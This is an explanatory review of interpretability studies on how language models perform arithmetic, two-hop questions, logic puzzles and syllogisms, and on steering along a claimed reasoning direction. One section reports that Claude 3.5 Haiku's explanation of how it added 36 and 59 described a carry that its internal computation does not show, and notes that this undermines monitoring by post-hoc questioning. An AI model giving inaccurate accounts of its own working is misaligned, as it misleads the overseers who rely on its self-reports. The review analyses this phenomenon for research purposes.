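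They then traced the calculation through GPT-J. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for both numbers to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

The main gap in the evidence is how the model performs the addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs combine the two helices with trigonometric identities, but they couldn't isolate that calculation. They have good evidence for the inputs and outputs of layers 14 to 18, but they infer the rotation in between. Their periodic formulas for individual neurons also recover only about 75% of the real neurons' performance.

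The helix did worse than the statistical summary on whole-number division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and simple equations, so number vectors probably contain structure that it doesn't capture. It also explained less of the calculation in Llama3.1-8B, which was by far the most accurate of the three models at 98%. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this is because Llama3.1-8B uses a different type of MLP.

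### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examines Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The paper's attribution graph for the prompt "36+59=" contains two main paths.

One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for the approximate size of each number lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to what Lindsey and colleagues call a lookup-table feature, which represents adding numbers with those endings. This leads to a feature for sums ending in 5.

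The numbers ending in 5 around 92 are 85, 95 and 105, and the closest is 95. Neither path carries a 1 from the units to the tens. The estimate is based on both whole numbers, so it already reflects the extra ten from 6 + 9.

Anthropic's researchers checked the paths by intervening on the model. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the model output 98, which keeps the tens digit but ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would predict, so the account isn't exact.

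The lookup feature for 6 + 9 also works in text that contains no explicit sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. Counting 36 years from 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the 6 + 9 feature with one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected if these features supply the last digit of the sum. A feature that only detected plus signs would not work in this citation or have this effect.

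The evidence has other limits. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. An attribution graph describes a substitute model built from interpretable features, which imitates the original imperfectly. The interventions are therefore important, because the researchers made them in Claude itself rather than in the substitute.

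### Claude's mistaken explanation

After Claude answered 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. They also traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before. The reply was partly right, since the model does look up 6 + 9, but it left out the estimate of size and described a carry that the graph gives no evidence of.

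Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Claude's stated method differs from its real one because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to do sums through adjustments to its weights. Nothing in training required the two to match. This is a simpler explanation than lying, and the mismatch doesn't show that Claude lied. A lie would require the model to represent its real method and give a different one, and nobody has found such a representation here.

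A model's plausible account of a method is poor evidence that the model used it. This is a problem for anyone hoping to monitor models by asking them afterwards how they reached an answer. An explanation given after the answer cannot have influenced it. Working that a model writes before answering can influence the answer, because later tokens can depend on it.

### Where the three accounts agree

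The features in Claude look much like the rules that Nikankin and colleagues found. "Near 92" is a range rule, and "ends in 5" is a digit pattern. The attribution graph also shows that some features feed others before any of them promotes an answer.

The helix is also compatible with rules of this kind. A neuron whose input is a wave of period 10, and which is active only near the wave's peak, responds to particular last digits, while one with a wave of period 100 responds to a range of numbers. The same neuron can therefore appear as a heuristic in one study and as part of a rotation in another. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) describes a group of 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that use periodic features to compute the sum of two numbers. In a related experiment, the researchers had to make their steering 10 times stronger to change the model's output. They take this as a sign that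 these features may not fully override later computation.

Researchers still disagree about how much of the calculation the waves explain. Nikankin and colleagues regard periodic features as one part of a larger mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark allow that rotation may be one of several methods within the same model. Finding waves in a model doesn't settle how much they explain. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), language models of many kinds develop periodic number representations, but only some training conditions arrange them so that a simple linear classifier can separate the numbers. When the researchers trained models on addition alone, with each number as a single token, the representation varied with the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. These results give little reason to expect all large models to use the same method.

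In all three accounts, attention moves information and MLPs combine it. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found this division in models that are good at arithmetic but not in models that are bad at it. The division could be a signature of competence, though it wouldn't distinguish rotation from a bag of heuristics.

### When a set of rules becomes an algorithm

A complete enough set of heuristics can be an algorithm. If the size path in Claude were always less than 5 away from the true sum, and the last-digit path were always right, only one number would fit both, and the method would never fail. For 36 + 59, the size path's estimate of 92 is within this limit, since it is 3 away from the true sum of 95.

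For the same sum, the model also combines inference (the answer depends on an intermediate result, the last digit), retrieval (it has memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5) and a heuristic (the estimate of 92). Models also lose arithmetic ability when researchers edit their weights to remove memorised text, possibly because they rely on many narrow, memorised rules.

Column addition uses the same small table of digit sums for numbers of any length. The two-path method, by contrast, has to estimate the total to within 5, which is easy for two-digit numbers but requires nearly full precision for six-digit ones. Range rules also need many more ranges for longer numbers. If a model relies on methods like these, its accuracy should fall as the numbers grow, and its mistakes should cluster where the total is hardest to estimate. Unfamiliar formats are another useful test, since a general method should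 still work once the model has identified the numbers and the operation.

### Symbols, code and word problems

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 models the same calculations as bare arithmetic expressions, Python code and word problems. Llama-3-8B solved 75.4% of the multiplication problems as bare expressions, 96.9% as code and 65.3% as word problems.

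The researchers looked for the important neurons in each format separately and found a small set common to all three. Removing this set sharply reduced performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. They then took calculations that a model solved in one format but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activations of random neurons corrected almost none.

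Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one arithmetic circuit and that failures come from how that circuit activates in a given run. The shared circuit is well supported. The repair is weaker evidence for the second claim, because the copied neurons are in layers 16 and above, where the answer is already forming. Copying them may simply transfer the finished answer, and it doesn't show what went wrong earlier in the failed run.

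The neurons' roles also varied more than the overlap suggests. Naganna and colleagues sorted each shared neuron into one or more families of heuristics. In Llama-3-8B, 53.9% of the addition neurons had exactly the same families in all three formats, but the average over the four operations was only 30.6%. Partial agreement was much higher and well above chance.

### Longer numbers

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested leading 2025 models on sums of two numbers with 1 to 100 digits each, asking for just the answer. Accuracy fell substantially with length in every model that worked without a code tool. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with one, because it usually wrote a short program to do the sum.

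Two kinds of mistake explained 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% by GPT-5. One is misalignment, where the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted by a few places. The other, which Bie and colleagues call a close carry error, is carrying a 1 from a column that adds up to 9 or failing to carry from a column that adds up to 10. For example, the model might answer 10 + 19 with a number in the thirties, or 11 + 19 with a number in the twenties.

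Misalignment depends partly on how a model divides numbers into tokens. GPT-5 splits numbers into three-digit tokens from the left, leaving any remaining one or two digits in a shorter token at the end. It was noticeably more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so that there was no short token. As a result, it sometimes added longer numbers more reliably than shorter ones, which would be unexpected if it used column addition.

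For close carries, Bie and colleagues propose a simple model. If each one goes wrong independently with probability p, a sum with n of them comes out right with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

For example, the formula gives 86% when p is 1% and there are 15 close carries. About a fifth of the columns in random sums are close carries, so sums of long numbers contain many. The formula matched the position of the first error fairly well, especially for Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, although several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry.

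Independent slips don't by themselves count against an algorithm, since people doing column addition also make them. Their location is better evidence, because someone who adds column by column has no particular reason to forget the carry in 5 + 5 more often than in 8 + 7. Someone who estimates whether a column reaches ten will have most trouble when the sum is close to ten. Models also write answers from left to right, so they commit to each digit before writing the ones to its right. The errors therefore fit estimation better than column-by-column addition, but Bie and colleagues examined only the models' outputs, not their internal computation.

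### Testing for the carry directly

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) applied the carry-swapping test imagined earlier for 47 + 38 to Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model. Its developers released versions from successive stages of training. The earliest version had learned from example answers, and the final one had also gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model when its final answer passes an automatic check. Both versions wrote out their working.

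Probes could predict the carries from the activations in both versions with similar accuracy. This is weak evidence that the model uses the carries. Whether two digits add up to 10 or more depends only on their sizes, so a linear probe could predict the carry from activations that encode the digits but not the carry itself.

The interventions mostly failed. Dalton tried to swap the carry between pairs of problems with opposite carries into one column, which should have changed only that column's digit. A method that learns which part of the activations to swap produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 pairs for the early version and 12.5% for the final one. Direct activation patching never produced it in another 64 pairs, and steering along the probes' directions also failed. As Dalton notes, the model may spread the carry over many places or represent it in a form these methods miss, so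 the results don't rule out column addition.

The carries in the written working had a clearer effect. Dalton prevented the model from attending to selected steps while it continued the solution. Hiding only the step that applied a carry did little more damage than hiding a random step, perhaps because the previous step also stated the carry. When Dalton hid both steps, the final version changed the relevant digit significantly more often than when he hid a random pair. Other digits changed too, and the model sometimes failed to finish, so the damage went beyond the carry.

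The final version's written steps also led to more correct answers than the earlier versions' steps, whichever version read them. On subtraction, the versions differed less in how strongly their predictions depended on written borrows, the counterpart of carries.

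## Intermediate results in multi-step questions and logic puzzles

There are many ways to add, so it is hard to say which intermediate results a model should have when it does arithmetic. The expected intermediate result is clearer for some questions in words. To derive the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to identify Texas, which appears in neither the question nor the answer. A researcher can look for a representation of Texas inside the model, replace it with one of another state, and check whether the answer changes to that state's capital. An intermediate result that passes this test fits the definition of inference at least as well as any other proposed signature.

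Researchers call these two-hop questions. Texas is the bridge entity, as Drew was in the question about Adam's mentor. A model could also produce "Austin" by association, without using the bridge entity, because Dallas and Austin are both large Texan cities that often appear in the same texts.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku with "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group the researchers named "say a capital", which makes capital cities in general more likely outputs. The model combines Texas with the request for a capital to arrive at Austin.

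The researchers grouped and labelled the features, then inhibited one group at a time in Claude itself by setting the group's features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but barely affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left the Texas features largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" led the model to continue with words that were not capitals. Claude therefore seems to represent the state and the kind of answer separately.

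In the most informative test, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that represented California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Claude answered "Sacramento". As in the carry test for 47 + 38, this change is what we would expect if the model derived the answer, but not if it relied on a stored link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers also swapped in places that are not US states. Some of these swaps needed a stronger intervention, perhaps because the features for those places fit less naturally into a circuit that normally handles states.

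The swap shows that the answer can depend on Texas, but the model may also reach it in other ways. Lindsey and colleagues write that Claude's two-step reasoning coexists with "shortcut" reasoning. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations found the same mixture in Gemma-2 2B, a much weaker open model, in a replication on the interpretability website Neuronpedia. In their graph, Texas features lead to "say Austin" features, while other paths run directly from Dallas to Austin.

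### The same steps in single neurons

Attribution graphs describe a substitute model, so some of the neat steps could come from how the substitute was trained. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead traced the ordinary MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For the Dallas question, they found that 257 neurons substantially influenced the output. They selected 23 that had especially meaningful descriptions, which a language model had written in earlier work. These fell into six groups that match those in Claude, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

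The researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand, so the resemblance to Claude is partly a result of that choice. Their interventions are better evidence, because when they suppressed the Texas neurons, the model still named a state capital, but for a different state.

They also studied one "say a capital" neuron in layer 23 across 50 questions of this type. By scaling its activation to between zero and twice its normal value, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions. For the Dallas question, the state would be "Texas". Naming Texas requires only the first hop, so this change is what one would expect if the model had found the bridge entity but failed to take the second step.

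### Why the second step can fail

Models often answer each step of a two-step question correctly when asked separately, but get the combined question wrong. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) traces the name for this problem, the compositionality gap, to work from 2023. It also summarises earlier studies in which a model retrieved the correct bridge entity (the answer to the first step), but its later layers often didn't use it.

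One possible reason is that a transformer applies each of its layers once, in a fixed order. In the prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. If the model identifies Lennon only in a late layer, and the fact about his wife is stored in earlier layers, those layers have already run before the model can use his identity to look her up.

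Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tested this explanation on six open models with 82,020 questions built from the database Wikidata. They first removed questions that a model could answer from an incomplete prompt, such as "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". This check, which resembles a surface baseline, excluded 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model. For each model, they then compared a sample of two-hop questions it answered correctly with a sample it got wrong despite answering both of the single questions correctly.

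They looked for the bridge entity using a method called Patchscopes. They took the activation vector at the word "Imagine" and inserted it into a different prompt, which lists names with short descriptions and ends in a placeholder. If the model then described John Lennon, they counted the vector as encoding him. The table shows how often this worked and the average layer at which it first worked.

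| Model | Bridge found, right answers | Bridge found, wrong answers | Mean layer, right answers | Mean layer, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56% | 41% | 8.9 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49% | 48% | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46% | 46% | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 27.1 | 29.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 75% | 78% | 5.4 | 4.9 |
| Pythia 12B | 73% | 61% | 5.0 | 6.3 |

In Llama 3 8B, the bridge entity was present just as often when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly, so detecting it barely helps predict whether that model will complete the derivation. It did appear three layers later in the failures, as the explanation predicts. But the delay was small in Llama 2 7B, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity appeared slightly earlier in the failures. Patchscopes also runs the vector through some of the model's layers a second time, and those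 layers may do part of the retrieval.

The final answer appeared later than the bridge entity, and at the last word of the prompt instead. Biran and colleagues used three methods to look for information moving from "Imagine" to that position, and at least one detected it in 71% to 97% of cases. In one method, they blocked the last position from attending to "Imagine" over seven layers and checked whether the answer changed. This test alone can't distinguish a derivation from a shortcut, because a direct association between the song and Yoko Ono would also require information about the song to reach the last position.

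In a back-patching experiment, researchers copied an activation from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position, so the model could process it through the layers in between again. This produced the right answer in 32% to 66% of the failed cases, depending on the model and the position. For Llama 3 8B, patching at the last word corrected 47%.

Biran and colleagues counted a failure as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs. They needed to know the answer to identify a pair that worked, so the rates are upper limits on what back-patching could achieve in practice. With so many attempts, some successes may also be due to chance. The experiment still shows that failed runs often contain enough information to reach the right answer, but it is weaker evidence that lateness caused all of those failures.

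*Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) describes a search for the attention heads that carry the bridge entity forward in two-hop questions. In a question about the capital of tennis player Rod Laver's country, for example, the bridge entity is Australia. The researchers scored each head on this question, on a question about Laver's nationality, and on a question about the capital of Australia. They kept heads that mattered for the first two but not for the third, which already names Australia in the prompt. This rules out heads that deal with capitals in general.

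A head that only carries the name "Rod Laver" could also pass, since the name is missing from the third question. The researchers therefore also used Patchscopes, for heads specific to one language, to check that the layer encoded the bridge entity. In one Korean example, the model produced "Australia" in English from the patched activation. Heads that worked across languages didn't have to pass this check.

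### Questions without shortcuts

Questions about well-known facts offer many shortcuts. Suppose a model has to name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, which the model could guess from her nationality without working out that the year was 1984.

Invented facts avoid this problem because no training text connects them to the answer. If a researcher teaches a model that a fictional woman lives in Dallas, and the model can then name her state without writing anything first, it must have combined the new fact with one from its earlier training. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers fine-tuned models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on synthetic facts. The models could combine a synthetic fact with a natural one, but they failed to combine two synthetic facts.

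Those successes are strong evidence of inference because the combined answer can't have been in the training data. The failures are harder to interpret. They would fit the account in *Hopping Too Late* if fine-tuning stores new facts only in early layers while familiar facts are also available in later ones, but the behaviour alone can't confirm this.

Newer models do better at answering multi-step questions without a chain of thought. The LessWrong post *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports a test with questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, and radon is element 86. Gemini 3 Pro solved 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions. Claude Opus 4 solved 31% and 7%, more than its successor Opus 4.5. The test didn't look for the intermediate result inside the models, but association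 would be a poor explanation for getting from Tesla to radon, since few texts are likely to mention both.

The ability to answer multi-step questions emerges slowly in models trained from scratch, even when the prompt contains all the facts. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. Each prompt gave three people's birth years, paired each of them with another person born in the same year, and asked when one of those other people was born. Guessing among the three years would be correct 33.3% of the time. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of that advantage. Changing the wording and the answer format made little difference.

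Models differ greatly in their ability to combine two facts, and this ability may also depend on whether a model has stored the facts or just read them. A probe for bridge entities that works well on one model and one kind of question may fail on others because there is less reasoning to detect.

### Knights and Knaves

Logic puzzles reduce the role of stored facts further. In a Knights and Knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose Zoe says, "Liam is a knave," and Liam says, "We are both knaves." Liam can't be a knight, because a knight would not call himself a knave. So he is lying, and since they are not both knaves, Zoe must be a knight. Liam's identity is the intermediate result. If Liam instead says, "At least one of us is a knave," he is a knight and Zoe is a knave, so a model that recalls the original solution will get both identities wrong.

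Chulin Xie and colleagues used this property in 2024 to measure memorisation. Their score is

memorisation = Acc × (1 − CR)

where Acc is the share of puzzles that the model solves, and CR is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after a small change. A model that solves 90% of the puzzles, and keeps 60% of those after the change, scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. A score near zero can mean either robust solving or almost no solving at all, so it makes sense only alongside the accuracy.

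After fine-tuning on such puzzles, models solved their training puzzles almost perfectly but often failed when Xie and colleagues changed them slightly. The fine-tuning also made the models better at new puzzles. Xie and colleagues concluded, partly from probes of the models' activations, that the models had learned to reason about the puzzles as well as memorising them. This resembles the small networks that learned a rule together with its exceptions. The score is calculated only from the models' behaviour.

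### A circuit for syllogisms

In another 2024 study, Geonhee Kim, Marco Valentino and André Freitas looked directly for the mechanism GPT-2 uses to complete syllogisms. A typical prompt has the form "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and the correct continuation is C.

The model initially tends to repeat the first premise, completing "all A are" with B. Some attention heads then detect that B, the middle term, has appeared twice, and they suppress it. Other heads copy the remaining candidate, C, to the end of the prompt. The researchers tested this account by patching activations between prompts and ablating components. They found the circuit sufficient and necessary for every form of syllogism on which the model was reasonably accurate.

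This mechanism works for arbitrary letters by suppressing the repeated term, which gives the right answer here because a valid conclusion leaves out the middle term. But suppression alone would also suggest C after "All A are B. All C are B", even though those premises don't establish whether all A are C. A circuit can therefore pass causal tests and work regardless of the sentences' content, yet implement a rule that gives the right answer only for some forms of argument.

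When the syllogisms used real words, additional heads that encode common knowledge contributed to the answer. Kim and colleagues describe this as world knowledge partly contaminating the reasoning mechanism. It resembles belief bias in people, who accept an invalid argument more readily when they already believe its conclusion.

### Everyday reasoning in people and models

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, asked whether this sensitivity to content is a defect of language models or a normal part of everyday reasoning. They wrote 433 short problems and gave them to 46 models and 142 people. In one problem, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the solver must choose whether Chicago is now north or south of Ali. It is still north, because turning around doesn't move Chicago. The answer is the same if a painting replaces Chicago, but people were right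 64% of the time about distant places and 58% about nearby objects.

People averaged 71% across all problems. Gemma-4-12b, the model whose answers best matched theirs, averaged 61%, and its scores by problem type correlated closely with human accuracy (r = 0.89). Stronger models made fewer of the mistakes people made. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, and both resembled people less.

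Changing a single word sometimes had a very large effect. When told that coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% of people correctly said that the coffee would get colder. Fewer than 1% gave the correct answer when the coffee was replaced with stew. To check whether people were just being careless, Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group and repeated the questions each person had got wrong. People tended to make the same mistakes again.

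This makes inattention an unlikely explanation, but a reasonable misreading is still plausible, because someone who misreads the text that way will do so again the second time. A reader told that someone turned on a stove may assume that the stew is on it, just as someone solving a word problem that mentions small kiwis may leave them out.

The researchers then examined the models' attention heads, which the paper sometimes calls neurons. For each problem, they wrote three versions that changed the relation and the answer, such as by replacing "north of" with "south of", and three that changed only the content, such as by replacing the painting with a mountain. They replaced a single head's activation with its activation from each version and measured how much the output changed. They called a head abstraction-sensitive if it responded mainly to the relation, and content-sensitive if it responded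 mainly to the object.

Gemma-4-12b contained heads of both types. When the researchers ablated the content-sensitive heads, the model's answers quickly became less similar to people's. Ablating the abstraction-sensitive heads reduced the similarity less than ablating random heads did. The result held when they combined 15 models and on a new set of problems that differed only in the objects mentioned.

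These experiments give good evidence that content-sensitive heads produce the human-like pattern of answers. They are less convincing about how the models reach correct answers, because correlation with human scores measures that poorly. For example, removing a head that represents "north of" equally well in every problem could lower all the model's scores by the same amount and leave the correlation unchanged. Ablating content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more than ablating abstraction-sensitive ones, but the statistical evidence for this difference was much weaker. The experiments also left out the MLPs, which do most of the combining in arithmetic and contain the Texas neurons in Llama.

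Studdiford and Lupyan accept that language models may also contain abstract world models. They reply to sceptics that people fail in the same way, so anyone who treats sensitivity to content as proof that a model doesn't really reason should say the same about people. They argue that pattern matching suits everyday problems, where details usually matter, and that people often rely on diagrams or pen and paper for formal logic.

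The reply counters the claim that content-sensitive mistakes rule out reasoning altogether, but it doesn't show that the models are making inferences, since people and models could both be using heuristics on these problems. People and models also failed in opposite directions in the riddle experiment. Fascendini and colleagues found that 90.8% of the models' errors on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there, while 57.6% of people's errors on the original riddles came from taking the question too literally. Shared mistakes on one set of problems are therefore weak evidence of a shared process, especially when researchers can inspect the process only in the models.

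### Two routes to one answer

Even a successful intervention can mislead if a model has several ways of reaching an answer. Suppose a model uses two routes to get from Dallas to Austin. The route through Texas adds 3 points to Austin's score, a direct association with Dallas adds 2, and no other capital gets more than 1. If a researcher removes Texas, Austin still wins, and she might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the route through the state. If she instead replaces Texas with California, Sacramento gets 3 points from that route and beats Austin's remaining 2, so she might wrongly conclude that the model uses only that route.

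Real models don't add up evidence this neatly, but the example shows why the scores of competing answers are more informative than the top answer alone. Arora and colleagues recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the original city while varying the strength of one neuron. Such measurements can reveal a route that is active but too weak to determine the answer.

An intermediate result can be present but seem to have no effect. In the Llama circuit for the Dallas question, one of the six groups of neurons represented the general idea of a state. Its neurons had high attribution scores, but steering them didn't change the model's top answer, while steering each of the other five groups did. The group may be unnecessary, or other neurons may supply the same information. Recording only the top answer is not enough to tell which.

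An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so it cannot show how often a model relies on each route. In the joint replication, Lindsey and colleagues compare such a graph to a trace of one run of a program. The Dallas graph can show that Claude used Texas as an intermediate step for that prompt, but estimating how often it takes such a step would require the same interventions on a large and varied set of questions, including those whose graphs are hard to interpret.

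## A single direction said to separate reasoning from recall

An intermediate result such as Texas is a signature for one question only, so for each new question a researcher has to work out in advance which result to look for. A measurement that worked for every question would be far more practical, and Hong and colleagues claim to have found one. They argue that a single direction in the residual stream controls how a model answers. In their account, when the activation lies far enough along this direction, the model is in a "thinking mode" and applies general rules. Otherwise it is in a "memorization mode" and does badly on altered versions of familiar problems.

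### Finding the direction

The method needs one set of questions that require reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3, and another that require only memory, such as the capital of the USA. Hong and colleagues ran a model on both sets and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question, just before the model began to answer. The direction at layer l is the difference between the two averages:

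rₗ = (mean of hₗ over reasoning questions) − (mean of hₗ over memory questions)

The projection r̂·h, where r̂ is r scaled to length one, gives a question's position on the scale from memory to reasoning. Researchers can steer the model by replacing h with h + αr, or ablate the direction by removing the part of h along r̂.

Suppose activations have only two entries, and the averages are (3, 1) for reasoning questions and (1, 1) for memory questions. Then r is (2, 0). Steering the activation (1, 1) with α = 0.1 gives (1.2, 1), which is slightly closer to the reasoning average. A negative α would move the activation away from it. Ablating r from (1, 1) gives (0, 1), which has no component along r. The main experiments use steering.

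Subtracting the averages cancels whatever the two sets of questions have in common and leaves the differences between them in r. If the reasoning questions contain more digits, for example, r will partly be a direction for digits. The meaning of r therefore depends on how the researchers chose the questions.

Hong and colleagues used six sets of questions, three for reasoning and three for memory. The reasoning questions came from GSM8K, from MGSM (grade-school problems translated into ten other languages) and from part of MMLU-Pro, a collection of exam questions with ten answer options. The memory questions came from PopQA, which asks for simple facts, from the humanities part of the Chinese exam collection C-Eval, and from the rest of MMLU-Pro. To divide MMLU-Pro, the researchers had GPT-4o rate each question from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.5 as reasoning.

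Hong and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. In each base model, one direction separated the two groups across subjects, languages and answer formats. The projections also followed GPT-4o's ratings closely, with a rank correlation of 0.840 in Llama and 0.752 in Mistral, where 1 would mean the same order. In three of the four families, the base and instruction-tuned versions had very similar profiles across layers. The researchers take this similarity as a sign that the direction forms during pretraining, when the model learns from raw text.

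### What the ratings measure

GPT-4o followed a scoring guide. It added 0.5 if a question contained numbers or percentages, 0.3 for each calculation step and 0.2 for a unit conversion, and it subtracted 0.4 if the answer appeared word for word in science textbooks. Numbers alone therefore put a question at the boundary between memory and reasoning, and a single calculation step puts it on the reasoning side. The guide also counts inferences about the humanities as memory. One of its examples is a legal question that scores only 0.35, although the guide describes it as requiring several steps of reasoning.

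In the published version of the paper, three members of the team rated 100 questions using the same guide as GPT-4o, and their average ratings had a rank correlation of 0.851 with GPT-4o's. Hong and colleagues conclude that the ratings are reliable. The ratings are reliable in the sense that people and GPT-4o apply the guide in much the same way, but the comparison doesn't test whether the guide correctly identifies reasoning, since all the raters used it.

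Even with a better guide, the ratings would describe only the questions, not what the model does with them. The researchers also take the activation before the model writes anything, when most of the derivation for a word problem is still to come. The projection can therefore show, at best, what kind of answer the model is preparing to give.

### Word counts do almost as well

Hong and colleagues argue that the direction can't reflect surface wording, because it works across languages, subjects and formats. This rules out many simple cues, since Chinese and English share hardly any words, but the direction could still reflect the presence of numbers, which appear in maths problems in every language.

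A surface baseline tests this more directly. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) ran several on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. The first attempt compared competition maths problems with PopQA questions, but prompt length alone separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.994. Pairing questions of nearly equal length left only 20. Nabi then matched the overall distribution of lengths instead, and got 200 maths problems and 200 factual questions from four datasets, including GSM8K and PopQA.

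On these 400 questions, length alone had an AUROC of 0.66. The difference-in-means direction reached 1.00 at its best layer, as did a probe given all 1,024 entries of the activation. But a classifier using only word counts, weighted towards rarer words (TF-IDF), reached 0.991. The direction misclassified about one of the 400 questions, and the word-count classifier misclassified about 16.

Nabi takes the gap to mean that the activations contain more than surface vocabulary. They probably do, but the extra information may not be about reasoning. The word-count classifier was trained on 320 questions at a time, while the model was trained on enough text to recognise a maths problem from words the classifier never saw. The direction already scored about 0.992 in the first of the model's 28 layers, which is too early for much computation, and that score is practically the same as the word-count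 classifier's.

Nabi concludes only that one direction separates these two groups of questions. The paper avoids the word "memorisation" for the factual group, because a model may infer a fact, and may solve a maths problem from a remembered template.

### Steering towards reasoning or memory

If the direction reflected only a question's topic, steering a model along it might not improve its answers. Hong and colleagues steered the four base models towards the reasoning side on reasoning questions and towards the memory side on memory questions. The table gives accuracy before and after steering, in percent.

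| Question set | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning | 24.2 → 33.5 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 11.3 → 16.5 |
| GSM8K | 49.0 → 53.1 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 11.5 → 12.3 |
| MGSM | 28.5 → 34.6 | 45.8 → 47.0 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 10.1 → 11.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, memory | 41.1 → 48.3 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 19.4 → 25.0 |
| PopQA | 33.4 → 35.6 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 19.2 → 20.1 |
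| C-Eval, humanities | 45.2 → 47.4 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 38.2 → 44.0 | 26.0 → 28.9 |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases and fell in none. However, the researchers chose the sign of α from the type of question, so using the method requires already knowing what it is supposed to detect. They also tuned the strength of steering on separate validation questions, in steps of 0.05. With the sign and strength chosen this way, an arbitrary direction might also produce gains of a point or two, like those on PopQA or Mistral's gain on GSM8K. Neither version of the paper reports the obvious control, which is to steer along random directions of the same length with the same tuning.

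Gemma's gain of 15.5 points on the MMLU-Pro reasoning questions is unlikely to be due to chance. Steering may have improved the model's reasoning, but it could also have raised the score by making the model write more briefly or state its final choice sooner, since the models had to answer within 200 tokens.

Hong and colleagues then looked at questions whose activations lay on the opposite side of the scale from GPT-4o's rating, such as factual questions with activations on the reasoning side. They kept the 184 MMLU-Pro questions of this kind that Llama had answered incorrectly. Steering the activations towards the side that matched each question's rating raised accuracy from 0 to 0.21. In one example, the model has to give the speed of a sound wave of frequency 4f, given that a wave of frequency f travels at speed v. Llama first calculated v/4. After steering towards memory, it answered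 correctly that the speed of sound doesn't depend on frequency.

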